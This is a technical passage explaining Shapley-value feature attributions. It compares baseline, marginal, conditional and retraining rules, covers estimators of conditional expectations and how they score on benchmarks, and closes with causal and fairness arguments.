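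The logical expression "1 OR 1", which exposed the weakness of LOCO, is small enough to work through by hand. Štrumbelj and Kononenko also used it to explain their replacement for retraining. Their method gives every possible combination of missing values the same weight, however often it occurs in the data, to avoid assuming which values matter more.

With neither input known, the average output over the four pairs is $v(\varnothing)=3/4$. The other three values of $v$ are all 1, so each input's share is half of the remaining 1/4, or 1/8.

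Štrumbelj and Kononenko reach the same answer through interactions. Each input alone contributes 1/4, but the two together also contribute only 1/4. Their interaction is therefore 1/4 − (1/4 + 1/4) = −1/4. Half of that goes to each input, which leaves each with 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8.

Retraining on the four pairs also gives 1/8, as the previous section showed, but the agreement depends on the four pairs being equally common. Substituting different values for the missing features also changes the answer.

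| Substitute values come from | $v(\varnothing)$ | Share of each input |
|---|---|---|
| all four pairs equally | 3/4 | 1/8 |
| (0,0) only | 0 | 1/2 |
| (0,1) only | 1 | 0 |
| (1,0) only | 1 | 0 |
| (1,1) only | 1 | 0 |
| (0,0) and (1,1) equally | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The first row is the average of the four single-pair rows, since (1/2 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1/8. If the inputs are independent and each is 1 only 10% of the time, the marginal rule gives each input a share of 0.405, because with neither input known the output would be 1 only 19% of the time. Uniform averaging would still give 1/8, which understates how much this pair of ones differs from a typical pair because it doesn't account for how rare ones are.

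### Fixed baselines

The single-pair rows of the table are baselines, and most of them give no credit to either input. With the baseline (1,1), this happens because switching off any feature whose value equals its baseline value leaves the input unchanged. Then $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every $S$, so the feature's share is zero however strongly the model depends on it.

With a black baseline, black pixels in an image get no credit, even if the model recognises an object by its dark outline. Chen and colleagues say that using the average image instead makes regions that resemble the average look less important than they are.

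In tabular data, a feature's share can depend on an arbitrary coding. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with all the baseline values set to zero. The model can be written as an intercept plus 10 for women, or as a higher intercept minus 10 for men. Both versions make identical predictions, but a baseline of zero means a man in the first and a woman in the second, so the same man's gender gets a share of 0 in the first and −10 in the second. With the mean as the baseline, the coding no longer matters. If half the people in the data are women, his gender gets −5 either way. But that baseline person is half female and half male, and a nonlinear model may treat such an input strangely. This problem is worse for categories with more than two values.

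Sundararajan and Najmi, who favour the baseline rule, see the zero share as an advantage. A rejected loan applicant may want to know about things they can change. Setting the baseline's age to the applicant's own age guarantees that age gets no credit, and the explanation divides the difference among the other features. This can help the applicant, but the same baseline would hide age discrimination from an auditor. Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge that choosing a baseline puts an extra burden on the user and that sometimes no choice is compelling. In such cases they suggest averaging over random baselines, which is the marginal rule.

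Averaging over background rows weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Each row that has the same value as the applicant for a feature contributes zero to that feature's share. If 95% of the rows have no previous default, and neither does the applicant, the share comes entirely from the other 5%. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain what sets the applicant apart, since having no default is common.

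### Rows that describe nobody

The main problem with the marginal rule is that pasting can create unrealistic combinations of values. In the four-applicant example, it combined an income of 80,000 dollars with debts of 0 and 10,000, although none of the recorded high earners owed so little. The model still scored those rows, but it had no similar cases to learn from. In a starker example from *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), a model uses both gender and pregnancy, and mixing values from different people produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

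Correlated features make such rows hard to avoid. Suppose ten features form five pairs of near-copies. A subset keeps a pair's values consistent only if it contains both features or neither. Of the 1,024 subsets, only 32 keep all five pairs consistent. In the other 992, at least one feature comes from the applicant and its near-copy from somebody else.

Hooker and Mentch measured the consequences for permutation importance, a related method that shuffles one column of the data and records how much the model's error grows. They generated data sets of 2,000 rows from a known linear equation with ten features, so they knew the correct ranking of the features. Features 1 to 5 had a coefficient of 1, and the others had coefficients from 0 to 1.5. They then trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees whose predictions are averaged), a small neural network and a linear regression.

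When the features were independent, all three models ranked them correctly. When features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked them above features 3, 4 and 5, which had the same coefficients, and often above feature 9, whose coefficient was 1.2. The linear regression kept the correct order, because a straight line fitted to linear data stays accurate in regions with no rows. The distortion therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible model, a combination Hooker and Mentch describe as very common.

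More data only partly reduces the distortion. In another simulation, they lowered the coefficients of features 1 and 2 to 0.8 and varied the number of rows from 100 to 5,000. At low correlations, the distortion disappeared as the data grew. At high correlations, it shrank, but the two features' average rank (higher means more important) stayed at 5 or above when it should have been 4.

To see where the error comes from, Hooker and Mentch used only two features, with a correlation of 0.9, and a label that depended on feature 1 alone. The 200 training points lay close to a diagonal, where both features were low or both were high. Shuffling feature 2 spread the test points over the whole square, including the two corners without training data. In those corners, a tree has to extend a prediction from one end of the diagonal or the other, and in many trees the choice depends on feature 2. The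 forest's predictions there therefore changed with feature 2, even though it had no effect on the label. When the researchers trained 100 neural networks on such data, the predictions varied much more between networks in the empty corners than near the diagonal, so the importance of a feature depended partly on chance.

These experiments measured permutation importance, not SHAP values. Permutation importance replaces one feature at a time and measures error over a whole data set, while SHAP replaces many combinations of features and divides a single prediction among the features. But when only one feature is missing, the marginal rule runs the model on the same kind of row that permutation importance uses, with one of the applicant's values replaced by somebody else's. The results show that flexible models can give unreliable predictions on such rows, but not how large the resulting errors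 in SHAP values are.

Hooker and Mentch also used a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features in real data. Temperature looked important when they shuffled it in the trained forest's inputs, but quite unimportant when they shuffled it and then trained a new forest. This is weaker evidence than the simulations because nobody knows the correct ranking. A new forest can recover much of the information in temperature from correlated features, so temperature may matter a lot to the original forest and still be easy to replace.

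Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, describe software built mainly for the conditional rule and argue that a model's output for implausible combinations has little practical relevance. They attribute the marginal rule's continued popularity to its much simpler computation and the easy-to-use SHAP software. Almost all the other packages they review compute only marginal Shapley values. The marginal rule is also popular because some researchers prefer to give no credit to features that the model ignores.

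### Images and text

A photograph has no natural blank value. Covert and colleagues list methods that set the missing pixels to zero or grey, extend the neighbouring pixels into the gap, or blur the region, although blurring leaves large shapes such as mountains recognisable. Other methods use a generative model to fill the gap with new image content that fits the visible part. This avoids unnatural patches, but the result also depends on a second model.

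The Shapley formula makes the problem of unnatural patches worse because it requires many images in which some regions are intact and others are blank. Sundararajan and Najmi contrast this with Integrated Gradients, which changes all the pixels together from the baseline to the original image. With a black baseline, its intermediate images are darker copies of the photograph, which look more natural than copies with some regions blacked out.

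In text, unlike in tables and images, missing features can be deleted, because a language model accepts inputs of different lengths. Deleting words needs no background data, and each subset takes one run of the model instead of 100. But deleting "not" from "the film was not good" leaves an ordinary sentence with the opposite meaning, and keeping only "film" and "not" leaves a fragment that few people would write. Deletion also moves the remaining words closer together. Putting a placeholder in each gap keeps them in position, but a model that rarely met the placeholder in training may respond to it as unpredictably as the forest did to the empty corners.

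## Conditional expectations as a substitute for retraining

The conditional rule avoids the unrealistic rows that the marginal rule creates. If the fitted model is perfect, the conditional rule also gives the same values as perfect retraining, so a lender could get the results of $2^n$ training runs from one.

### Why the two predictions agree

Let $Y$ be the label, which is 1 if an applicant repays the loan and 0 if not. Retraining on a subset $S$ means looking for a function $g$ of the known features that makes the mean squared error as small as possible. That error has two parts:

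$$E\bigl[(Y-g(X_S))^2\bigr]=E\bigl[(Y-E[Y\mid X_S])^2\bigr]+E\bigl[(E[Y\mid X_S]-g(X_S))^2\bigr].$$

There is no cross term, because $Y-E[Y\mid X_S]$ averages zero among people with the same known values. The choice of $g$ affects only the last part, which is zero when $g(x_S)=E[Y\mid X_S=x_S]$. The best retrained model therefore predicts the average label among people with the applicant's known values. By the same reasoning, the best model with every feature known is $f(x)=E[Y\mid X=x]$. Averaging that model over the missing features gives

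$$E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]=E\bigl[E[Y\mid X]\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]=E[Y\mid X_S=x_S].$$

The last step uses the law of iterated expectations. If we average the averages of several groups, weighted by their size, we get the average of everyone in them.

Suppose the lender has made loans to 200 people who earn 80,000 dollars. Half of them owed 30,000 dollars, and 66 of those repaid. The other half owed 40,000, and 50 of those repaid. A model that uses both income and debt predicts 0.66 for the first group and 0.50 for the second, and the conditional rule averages these to 0.58. The best prediction for a model trained on income alone is also 0.58, because 116 of the 200 repaid. The marginal rule gave a different value, 0.73, in the previous section's example.

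### The same result for classifiers

Many classifiers have more than two classes and are trained by minimising cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. The supplement to *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) proves the matching result for these classifiers. The paper introduced SAGE, which divides a model's performance over a whole data set among the features.

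The proof again splits the expected loss into two parts. One is the uncertainty about the class that remains when all the features are known, which no model can reduce. The other is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true class probabilities and the predicted ones. This divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are the same, so the best classifier returns the true probabilities $p(y\mid x)$. Statisticians call it the Bayes classifier. Averaging it over the missing features gives

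$$E\bigl[p(y\mid X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]=p(y\mid x_S),$$

which is the Bayes classifier for the features in $S$. Covert and colleagues extend the result to all strictly proper scoring rules, losses that have their minimum only at the true probabilities. They also point out that the marginal rule breaks the connection, since averaging an optimal model that way no longer gives an optimal model for $S$. Their own SAGE experiments use the marginal rule anyway, because it is practical, and they encourage others to find a way around it.

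Not every loss has this property. A model trained to minimise absolute error predicts medians. Suppose three borrowers with small debts cost the lender 0, 0 and 10 dollars, and three with large debts cost it 10 dollars each. A model that uses debt predicts 0 for the first group and 10 for the second, an average of 5. A model retrained without debt predicts the median of all six costs, which is 10.

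Whether averaging over a missing feature matches retraining also depends on the scale of the output. Analysts often explain a classifier's log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of its probability $p$. Suppose $p$ is 0.5 or 0.9 equally often, depending on the missing feature. The average probability is 0.7, as retraining would give, but the average log-odds corresponds to a probability of 0.75.

### What happens when the conditions fail

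The derivation assumes that the fitted model returns the true average label for its inputs, that each retrained model does the same for its own subset of features, and that there is enough data to find both. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert et al.) acknowledges that models are rarely optimal in practice, so the question is how much the results from conditional expectations differ from those from retraining.

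For errors in the fitted model, the answer is exact. Write $e(x)=f(x)-E[Y\mid X=x]$ for the error at input $x$. The conditional rule then gives

$$v(S)=E[Y\mid X_S=x_S]+E[e(X)\mid X_S=x_S].$$

The conditional expectation differs from perfect retraining by the fitted model's average error among people with the same known values. If the lender's model scores all high earners 0.10 too high, the value for income alone is 0.68 instead of 0.58. If it instead scores high earners who owe 30,000 dollars 0.05 too high and those who owe 40,000 dollars 0.05 too low, the errors cancel and the value is still 0.58, which matches retraining even though the individual scores are wrong.

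The overfitted neural network that Štrumbelj and Kononenko trained on data with labels unrelated to the features is an extreme case. Perfect models would predict the average label for every subset of features, so every feature's share would be zero. The conditional rule instead divides up the network's actual score, including the effects of accidental patterns it learned.

The retrained models can also be inaccurate. Suppose $y=x_1+x_2$, where $x_1$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and $x_2$ is always $x_1^2$. A linear regression on both features is exact. When only $x_1$ is known, the conditional rule gives $x_1+x_1^2$, which is 2 at $x_1=1$. A linear regression retrained on $x_1$ can fit only a straight line, $x_1+2/3$, which gives 1.67 at the same point, so the conditional rule is closer to the truth than retraining. A learning algorithm that suits the full set of features may be too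 rigid for a subset, and the results of retraining then reflect the algorithm's limitations as well as the loss of information.

The effect of limited data is harder to determine. In the example with 200 high earners, the two rules agree exactly even if the repayment rates are unrepresentative, because both models average the labels of the same 200 people. But with ten features, hardly any two applicants share all ten values, so the learning algorithm has to generalise from similar people. It generalises differently with ten columns than with two, so the rules no longer agree exactly. The conditional rule also has the problem that how the missing features vary must be estimated from limited data.

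### Refitting to labels and refitting to outputs

One way to estimate the conditional rule is to delete columns and train a new model for every subset, as in retraining, but with the fitted model's output $f(x)$ as the target instead of the label $y$. The following table compares the two methods, using the lender's model that scores all high earners 0.10 too high.

| | Refitting to labels | Refitting to outputs |
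|---|---|---|
| Target for each training row | $y$ | $f(x)$ |
| Best prediction under squared error | $E[Y\mid X_S=x_S]$ | $E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$ |
| Rule it estimates | retraining | conditional |
| Requires | labels | access to the fitted model |
| Value for an income of 80,000 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

Refitting to the model's outputs works for any fitted model, good or bad. The supplement on SAGE shows that, of all functions of the known features, the conditional average is closest to $f$ in mean squared error. A regression that minimises squared distance from $f(x)$ therefore estimates that average. This makes the method suitable for the overfitted network, for which retraining gives poor explanations.

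Outputs are also less noisy than labels. A label is 0 or 1, while the fitted model's scores for the 200 high earners are all within 0.08 of their average. With 200 randomly drawn high earners, the standard error is about 0.035 for the average label and about 0.006 for the average score. Refitting to outputs can therefore take far fewer rows to reach the same precision, although it also reproduces any error in the fitted model.

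Refitting to the model's outputs and refitting to the labels are easy to confuse because they have similar names in the literature. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) calls refitting to outputs "separate regression", and cites Lipovetsky and Conklin and the 2009 method of Strumbelj and colleagues as related ideas. Those earlier methods refit to labels, and *Explaining by Removing* lists them under "separate models". Refitting to outputs doesn't reduce the number of training runs. With ten features it takes 1,022, one for every subset except the empty and full ones.

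### Drawing realistic values for the missing features

Most other estimators of the conditional rule keep the pasting procedure from the previous section but draw values that are plausible given the applicant's known features. The next table shows how much computation these estimators need for ten features if we evaluate every subset with 100 draws each. It also includes the estimators that predict the average directly.

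| Estimator | Models to train beforehand | Model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby rows | none | up to 102,200 |
| Gaussian or copula | none, only means and correlations | 102,200 |
| Conditional trees | 1,022 | up to 102,200 |
| Variational autoencoder | 1 | 102,200 |
| One regression per subset | 1,022 | 1,022, of the regressions |
| One surrogate | 1 | 1,022, of the surrogate |
| Masked training | none beyond the model itself | 1,022 |

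The most direct approach is to use only background rows that match the applicant on every known feature. Exact matches are very rare for continuous features such as income, so the nearby-rows method accepts approximate ones. In the version that Olsen and colleagues tested, the software computes the distance from the applicant to each row, using only the known features and adjusting for their spread and correlation. It converts the distances into weights that fall off along a bell curve, and keeps just enough of the highest-weighted rows to make up, for example, 95% of the total weight. It then fills in the applicant's missing features with values from each of these rows and takes a weighted average of the model's outputs.

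The result depends on the width of the bell curve. In the earlier example with four recorded applicants, a narrow curve keeps only the two high earners and gives 0.58. A very wide one weights all four equally and gives 0.73, the same as the marginal rule. With many known features, even the nearest rows are far away, and the user must choose between averaging a handful of rows and including people who aren't similar. The distance measure used here also requires numerical features.

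A Gaussian model avoids the shortage of matching rows by assuming that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, which is determined by their means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$. Given the known values, the missing features are then normal too, with mean and covariance

$$\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-\mu_S)\quad\text{and}\quad\Sigma_{\bar S\bar S}-\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{S\bar S}.$$

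For the four recorded applicants, the formula gives a mean debt of 35,000 dollars at an income of 80,000, with a standard deviation of 5,000. This fits the two recorded debts of 30,000 and 40,000. At an income of 20,000, the mean is 5,000 with the same standard deviation, so about 16% of the sampled debts are negative. The method is easy to set up, but it can produce impossible values when the data aren't normally distributed, and it requires categories such as occupation to be coded as numbers first.

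A Gaussian copula keeps each feature's own distribution and assumes normality only for how the features depend on one another. The software replaces each value with the normal value of the same rank, so the median becomes 0 and the 84th percentile becomes about 1. It draws the missing features with the Gaussian formula, then uses the same ranks to convert the draws back to the original scale, which keeps debts within the recorded range. The method still misses patterns that ranks and correlations can't express, such as debts that are large for both the poorest and the richest applicants, and it has the same difficulty with categories.

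Conditional inference trees do not assume that the features are normally distributed. For each subset, the software grows a decision tree that uses the known features to predict all the missing ones together, choosing which feature to split on with significance tests. It then draws values from the training rows that fall in the same leaf as the applicant. This works with categorical features and keeps each row's values for the missing features together. But it requires a tree for every subset, and people in the same leaf can still differ a good deal.

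A variational autoencoder is a neural network that learns the distribution of the data by compressing each row into a few random numbers and reconstructing the row from them. Olsen and colleagues use a variant that trains on rows with some features hidden and learns to generate plausible values for the hidden features. One network can then generate samples for every subset of features, and it also handles categorical features. It takes much longer to train than the simpler methods.

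None of these samplers depends on the fitted model, so the same draws can be reused to explain several models trained on the same data. Computing the explanations still takes about as long as under the marginal rule.

### Predicting the average directly

Refitting to outputs reverses that balance. Training a regression for each subset requires the fitted model's output on every training row once, and the fitted model is not needed after that. With ten features, a new explanation takes 1,022 quick predictions. Olsen and colleagues suggest that developers train the regressions alongside the model, so that users get an explanation almost as soon as a prediction. Any regression method works if it is flexible enough to approximate the fitted model. Olsen and colleagues found that most methods needed tuning, which adds to the already large number of training runs.

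A surrogate replaces all those regressions with one model. Most models need inputs of fixed length, so Olsen and colleagues write each subset as a row with twice as many columns as there are features. The first half holds the known values, with zeros in the gaps, and the second half marks missing features with ones. Our applicant earns 65,000 dollars and has been in the job for nine years. The row is (65, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1) when only income is known and (65, 0, 9, 0, 1, 0) when income and years are known. The target for both rows is the applicant's score, 0.70. The markers let the surrogate distinguish a missing debt from a debt of zero.

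Writing out every subset for every applicant produces a very large table. With eight features, a thousand rows become 254,000, and with 16 features they become about 65.5 million. Neural-network surrogates avoid the table by drawing a random subset for each row during training. In either case, a single model has to solve $2^n-2$ different problems, so it may do worse on each subset than a separate regression for that subset would.

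The random subsets must not depend on the data. If training hid debt more often when it was large, the surrogate would learn to associate a missing debt value with large debt, and its predictions would no longer equal the conditional average. Covert and colleagues find this fault in L2X, an explanation method that trains its surrogate on subsets chosen separately for each input.

Masked training removes the need for an additional model. The developer hides random features from the start, while training the model that will make the real predictions. The only difference from a surrogate is in the target. For a loss $\ell$, the two procedures look for the function $F$ that minimises

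$$E\bigl[\ell(F(X_S),f(X))\bigr]\ \text{(surrogate)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad E\bigl[\ell(F(X_S),Y)\bigr]\ \text{(masked training)}.$$

A masked model accepts inputs with missing features, so computing $v(S)$ takes one run. It may still represent a missing feature with a zero, but it is trained to treat that zero as "missing", unlike a model under the baseline rule. This training also solves the problem of a placeholder word that rarely appears in a language model's training data.

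A masked model is trained to predict the label, so it is a low-compute form of retraining in which all the subset models share one set of parameters. Covert and colleagues prove that it agrees with the conditional rule if it reaches the optimum for every subset. If it doesn't reach that optimum, its prediction for a subset can differ from the average of its own predictions on complete rows. The method also requires the labels and control over training. A bank with a model already in use would have to replace it, and the new model might predict less well on complete applications because it also has to handle many incomplete ones.

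### A score that needs no true answer

With real data, nobody knows the true conditional average, so it seems impossible to say which estimator comes closest. Olsen and colleagues use a score proposed by Frye and colleagues, $\mathrm{MSE}_v$, that gets around this. For $t$ test rows and an estimate $\hat v$, it is

$$\mathrm{MSE}_v=\frac{1}{2^n-2}\sum_{S\ne\varnothing,N}\ \frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t}\bigl(f(x^{(k)})-\hat v(S,x^{(k)})\bigr)^2.$$

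The score compares each estimate with the fitted model's output on the complete row, and lower is better. This looks like the wrong comparison, because an estimate made without debt shouldn't equal a prediction made with it. But the split used to derive the best retrained model applies here too. For each subset,

$$E\bigl[(f(X)-\hat v)^2\bigr]=E\bigl[(f(X)-v)^2\bigr]+E\bigl[(v-\hat v)^2\bigr],$$

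where $v$ is the true conditional average. The first term on the right is the same for every estimator, so any difference between two scores comes from their squared distances to $v$.

Both rules can be checked against the two high earners, whose scores are 0.66 and 0.50. The conditional rule gives 0.58, which is off by 0.08 in each case, for a mean squared error of 0.0064. The marginal rule gives 0.73, which is off by 0.07 and 0.23, for a mean squared error of 0.0289. The difference between the two errors, 0.0225, is the square of 0.15, the distance between 0.73 and 0.58.

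Since the fixed term is unknown, the score can rank estimators but can't show how close the best one is to the truth. It also evaluates the value function, while users see the Shapley values. If an estimate is too high by the same amount for every subset except the empty and full ones, the errors cancel in the Shapley formula and the Shapley values are exactly right, but $\mathrm{MSE}_v$ gets worse. The score and the formula also weight subsets differently. With ten features, about two thirds of the subsets that the score averages over have four, five or six features, and only 2% have one or nine. The Shapley formula gives every subset size the same total weight, so the score gives little weight to some of the subsets that matter most. In simulations where Olsen and colleagues could compute the true Shapley values, though, the score and the actual error ranked the estimators very similarly.

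### How the estimators compare

Those simulations used eight features, drawn from a known distribution with correlations ranging from none to strong, and usually 1,000 training rows. The most accurate estimators assumed the correct distribution, a large advantage that users of real data seldom have. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, repeated the hardest simulation and then replaced the normal distribution with the Burr distribution, which allows only positive values. The methods that assume a particular distribution became notably less accurate. Fitting one regression per subset did relatively better as the features became more dependent. Olsen and colleagues caution that they tuned the regressions and surrogates but not the samplers, which favoured the regressions.

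They then turned to real data. Abalone has 4,177 shellfish, whose age is predicted from measurements of size and weight using projection pursuit regression, which adds up smooth curves of weighted sums of the features. Diabetes has 442 patients, and its model is a regression on six combinations of the features. Wine has 1,599 red wines with quality ratings, modeled with a random forest. Adult has 30,162 people from a census, and its model uses CatBoost, a tree-ensemble method, to predict the probability of earning over 50,000 dollars. The table gives a selection of the $\mathrm{MSE}_v$ scores, with the number of features and the average absolute correlation between the continuous ones.

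| Estimator | Abalone (7 features, 0.89) | Diabetes (10, 0.35) | Wine (11, 0.20) | Adult (14, 0.06) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming independence | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Nearby rows | 1.540 | 0.143 | 0.088 | – |
| Gaussian | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| Conditional trees | 1.393 | 0.158 | 0.102 | – |
| Variational autoencoder | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
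| Linear regression per subset | 1.684 | 0.126 | 0.146 | 0.043 |
| Projection pursuit per subset | 1.169 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
| Random forest per subset | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| CatBoost per subset | 1.190 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.026 |
| Best neural surrogate | 1.169 | 0.135 | 0.130 | 0.045 |

Assuming independence, which amounts to the marginal rule, is by far the worst choice on Abalone, with a score seven times the autoencoder's. On Adult its score is only one and a half times as high. Olsen and Christensen reprint these scores alongside those for TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables that does slightly better on Abalone, and the figures agree: 8.679 against 1.182, and 0.041 against 0.027. (The original study also lists a second run of the independence method on Abalone, with a score of 8.672.)

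The gap on Adult is larger than it looks. The difference of 0.014 is in squared probabilities, and its square root is about 0.12. So the independence method's values typically miss the conditional average by at least 12 percentage points, apart from sampling error, which could be considerable with only 162 test rows. The low average correlation is misleading because it leaves out categorical features such as marital status and relationship within the household, which are obviously connected. Average correlation is a poor guide for Wine too. Its features are less correlated than those of Diabetes, yet the independence method does worse on it relative to the best method.

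A bad estimate of the conditional rule can score worse than assuming independence. On Adult, this happened with a linear regression per subset and with the best neural surrogate, and another surrogate scored 0.085, twice as high as independence. Linear regression was also slightly worse than independence on Wine, where the fitted model is a random forest. On Diabetes, where the fitted model is linear, it did as well as any method in the study. Olsen and colleagues recommend regressions of the same form as the fitted model, and such a regression had or shared the lowest score on all four data sets. However, several of the margins are tiny, and the $x_1+x_1^2$ example shows that the average of a linear model need not be linear.

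The computing times vary far more than the scores. On Abalone, projection pursuit took just over two minutes, the autoencoder two and a half hours and the best neural surrogate nearly four days of processor time. On Adult, assuming independence took 70 minutes, the autoencoder five and a half days, CatBoost 35 days and the random forest 98 days. Much of the regressions' time went into tuning and training, which are done only once. The conditional trees would have taken too long on Adult. The surrogates that require the full table ran out of memory there, because 30,000 rows became 491 million.

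These scores measure only closeness to the conditional rule. They don't show whether that rule is the right target, so the marginal rule's score of 8.679 doesn't count against it for someone who wants the marginal rule's answer. The study also doesn't test the connection to retraining, because every regression and surrogate in it was trained on the fitted model's outputs. If the Abalone model has systematic errors, an estimator with a perfect score would reproduce them in every subset, while models retrained on the abalones' recorded ages might not.

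## When the three methods give different answers

The marginal, conditional and retraining rules can give different answers even on a data set with only two binary features. Suppose each feature is 1 in half the rows and the two features agree in 90% of all rows, so (1,1) and (0,0) each make up 45% of the rows, and (1,0) and (0,1) each make up 5%. The label always equals feature 1. We want to explain the prediction for the instance (1,1). With two features, the Shapley value of each is the average of what it adds to the prediction when it comes first and when it comes second.

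### One data set, two fitted models

Suppose the learning algorithm finds the exact answer, $f(x)=x_1$. The three rules agree on three of the four values: 0.5 when neither feature is known, 1 when feature 1 is known, and 1 when both are. They differ when only feature 2 is known. The marginal rule draws feature 1 from all the rows, which gives 0.5. The conditional rule draws it only from the rows where feature 2 is 1. Feature 1 is also 1 in 90% of those rows, so the result is 0.9. A model retrained on feature 2 alone predicts the average label in the same rows, which is also 0.9.

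Now suppose the algorithm returns $f(x)=(x_1+x_2)/2$ when it has both features, but the best possible predictor when it has only one. Principal-components regression with a single component does this in this example, because it merges overlapping features into one combined feature before fitting, and with one feature there is nothing to merge. When only feature 1 is known, the marginal rule gives (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 and the conditional rule gives (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95. These values are the same when only feature 2 is known, because the function treats the two features alike. The retrained models still predict 1 from feature 1 and 0.9 from feature 2.

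| Fitted model and rule | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Share of feature 1 | Share of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $x_1$, conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| $x_1$, retraining | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$, marginal | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$, conditional | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
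| $(x_1+x_2)/2$, retraining | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

With the first model, the conditional rule matches retraining because every model involved is optimal. The averaging model predicts 0.5 whenever the features disagree, which isn't optimal, so the conditional rule no longer matches retraining.

The retraining shares are the same for both fitted models because the calculation uses the fitted model only for $v(\{1,2\})$, and both models return 1 for this instance. The other values come from the data and the learning algorithm. For the instance (1,0), the averaging model returns 0.5 instead of 1, which changes the retraining shares from 0.7 and −0.2 to 0.45 and −0.45. Even there, only one of the four values depends on the fitted model, and with ten features it would be one of 1,024. Retraining therefore describes the data and the learning procedure rather than the fitted function,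 which is what the marginal and conditional rules describe.

### What an explanation can be faithful to

Suppose an analyst reports shares of 0.5 and 0 for the model $f(x)=x_1$. These are exactly right under the marginal rule, but each is off by 0.2 as an estimate of the retraining share. More computing would not change this, because the calculation involved no sampling or estimation. Approximation error can only be defined relative to a target. Lundberg and Lee made the conditional rule the target when they presented the marginal rule as an approximation to it. Someone who wants the marginal rule's answer would instead say the conditional rule is off by 0.2.

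"Fidelity", the usual word for how well an explanation matches the thing explained, has the same gap. An explanation can be faithful to the fitted function on every possible input, to that function's outputs on inputs that actually occur, or to the relationship between the features and the label. Suppose our two features agreed in every row. Then $x_1$, $x_2$ and their average would be different functions with identical outputs on all the data. The marginal rule would give feature 1 a share of 0.5, 0 or 0.25, depending on which function the algorithm returned. The conditional rule would give each feature 0.25 in all three cases, and so would optimal retraining. Much of the dispute between the marginal and conditional rules is about whether the difference between such functions matters. (Papers on the subject often call the marginal rule "interventional" or "off-manifold", and the conditional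 rule "observational" or "on-manifold".)

### Changing the inputs of a program

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal rule is the correct target and not just a shortcut. They separate an applicant's real features from the numbers that someone enters into the program. In the world, income and debt may have common causes. In the program, only the entered numbers cause the output, and typing a different income leaves the debt field alone. The missing inputs therefore keep their ordinary joint distribution, whatever the known ones are:

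$$E[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=E[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})].$$

The *do* notation, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means setting a variable instead of observing it. The right-hand side is the marginal rule. The derivation doesn't require knowing how income and debt affect each other in the world.

Janzing and colleagues use the model $f(x)=x_1$ as their main example, with two features that always have the same value. The conditional rule gives half the credit to the feature the model doesn't use. They wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional average, because they think this moves the software away from the right answer.

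Their experiments add less than the argument does. They used linear models on simulated data with three and ten features, and on columns drawn at random from a data set of smartphone motion measurements. In each of 1,000 runs, they compared the marginal and conditional shares with the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. The marginal shares came much closer to this product. But the marginal rule gives that same product for any linear model, so the experiments show how far the conditional rule departs from the marginal one, but not which is right.

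*Do* can also refer to changes in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) fills in the missing features according to what would happen to them if someone changed the known ones. If two features are correlated only because of a common cause, changing one doesn't affect the other, and the result is the marginal rule. If each influences the other, the result is the conditional rule. If only one influences the other, the direction matters. In our example with $f(x)=x_1$, if feature 2 influences feature 1, setting feature 2 to 1 makes feature 1 likely to be 1, and the shares are 0.3 and 0.2. If feature 1 influences feature 2, the shares are 0.5 and 0. These cases can't be distinguished by correlations alone, so the method needs causal knowledge from elsewhere.

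### Keeping to inputs that occur

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend the conditional rule. They object to judging a model by its outputs outside the data manifold, the part of the feature space where real data lie. They make the familiar argument that a model's outputs for implausible rows are unreliable. They also argue that a developer can exploit those rows to hide how a model treats people.

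Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the sex field. The altered network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, but sex now had a marginal share of zero. The conditional shares were similar for both networks. They conclude that the marginal rule had hidden a bias, since the two networks treat men and women in nearly the same way.

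The zero still correctly answers a narrower question, whether changing the sex field changes the output. A positive conditional share also doesn't prove that a model has reconstructed sex from other fields. Suppose feature 2 in our example is sex and feature 1 is a relevant qualification. The conditional rule gives sex a share of 0.2 even though the model uses only the qualification. Whether that counts as a bias depends on why the qualification and sex are related, which the shares can't show.

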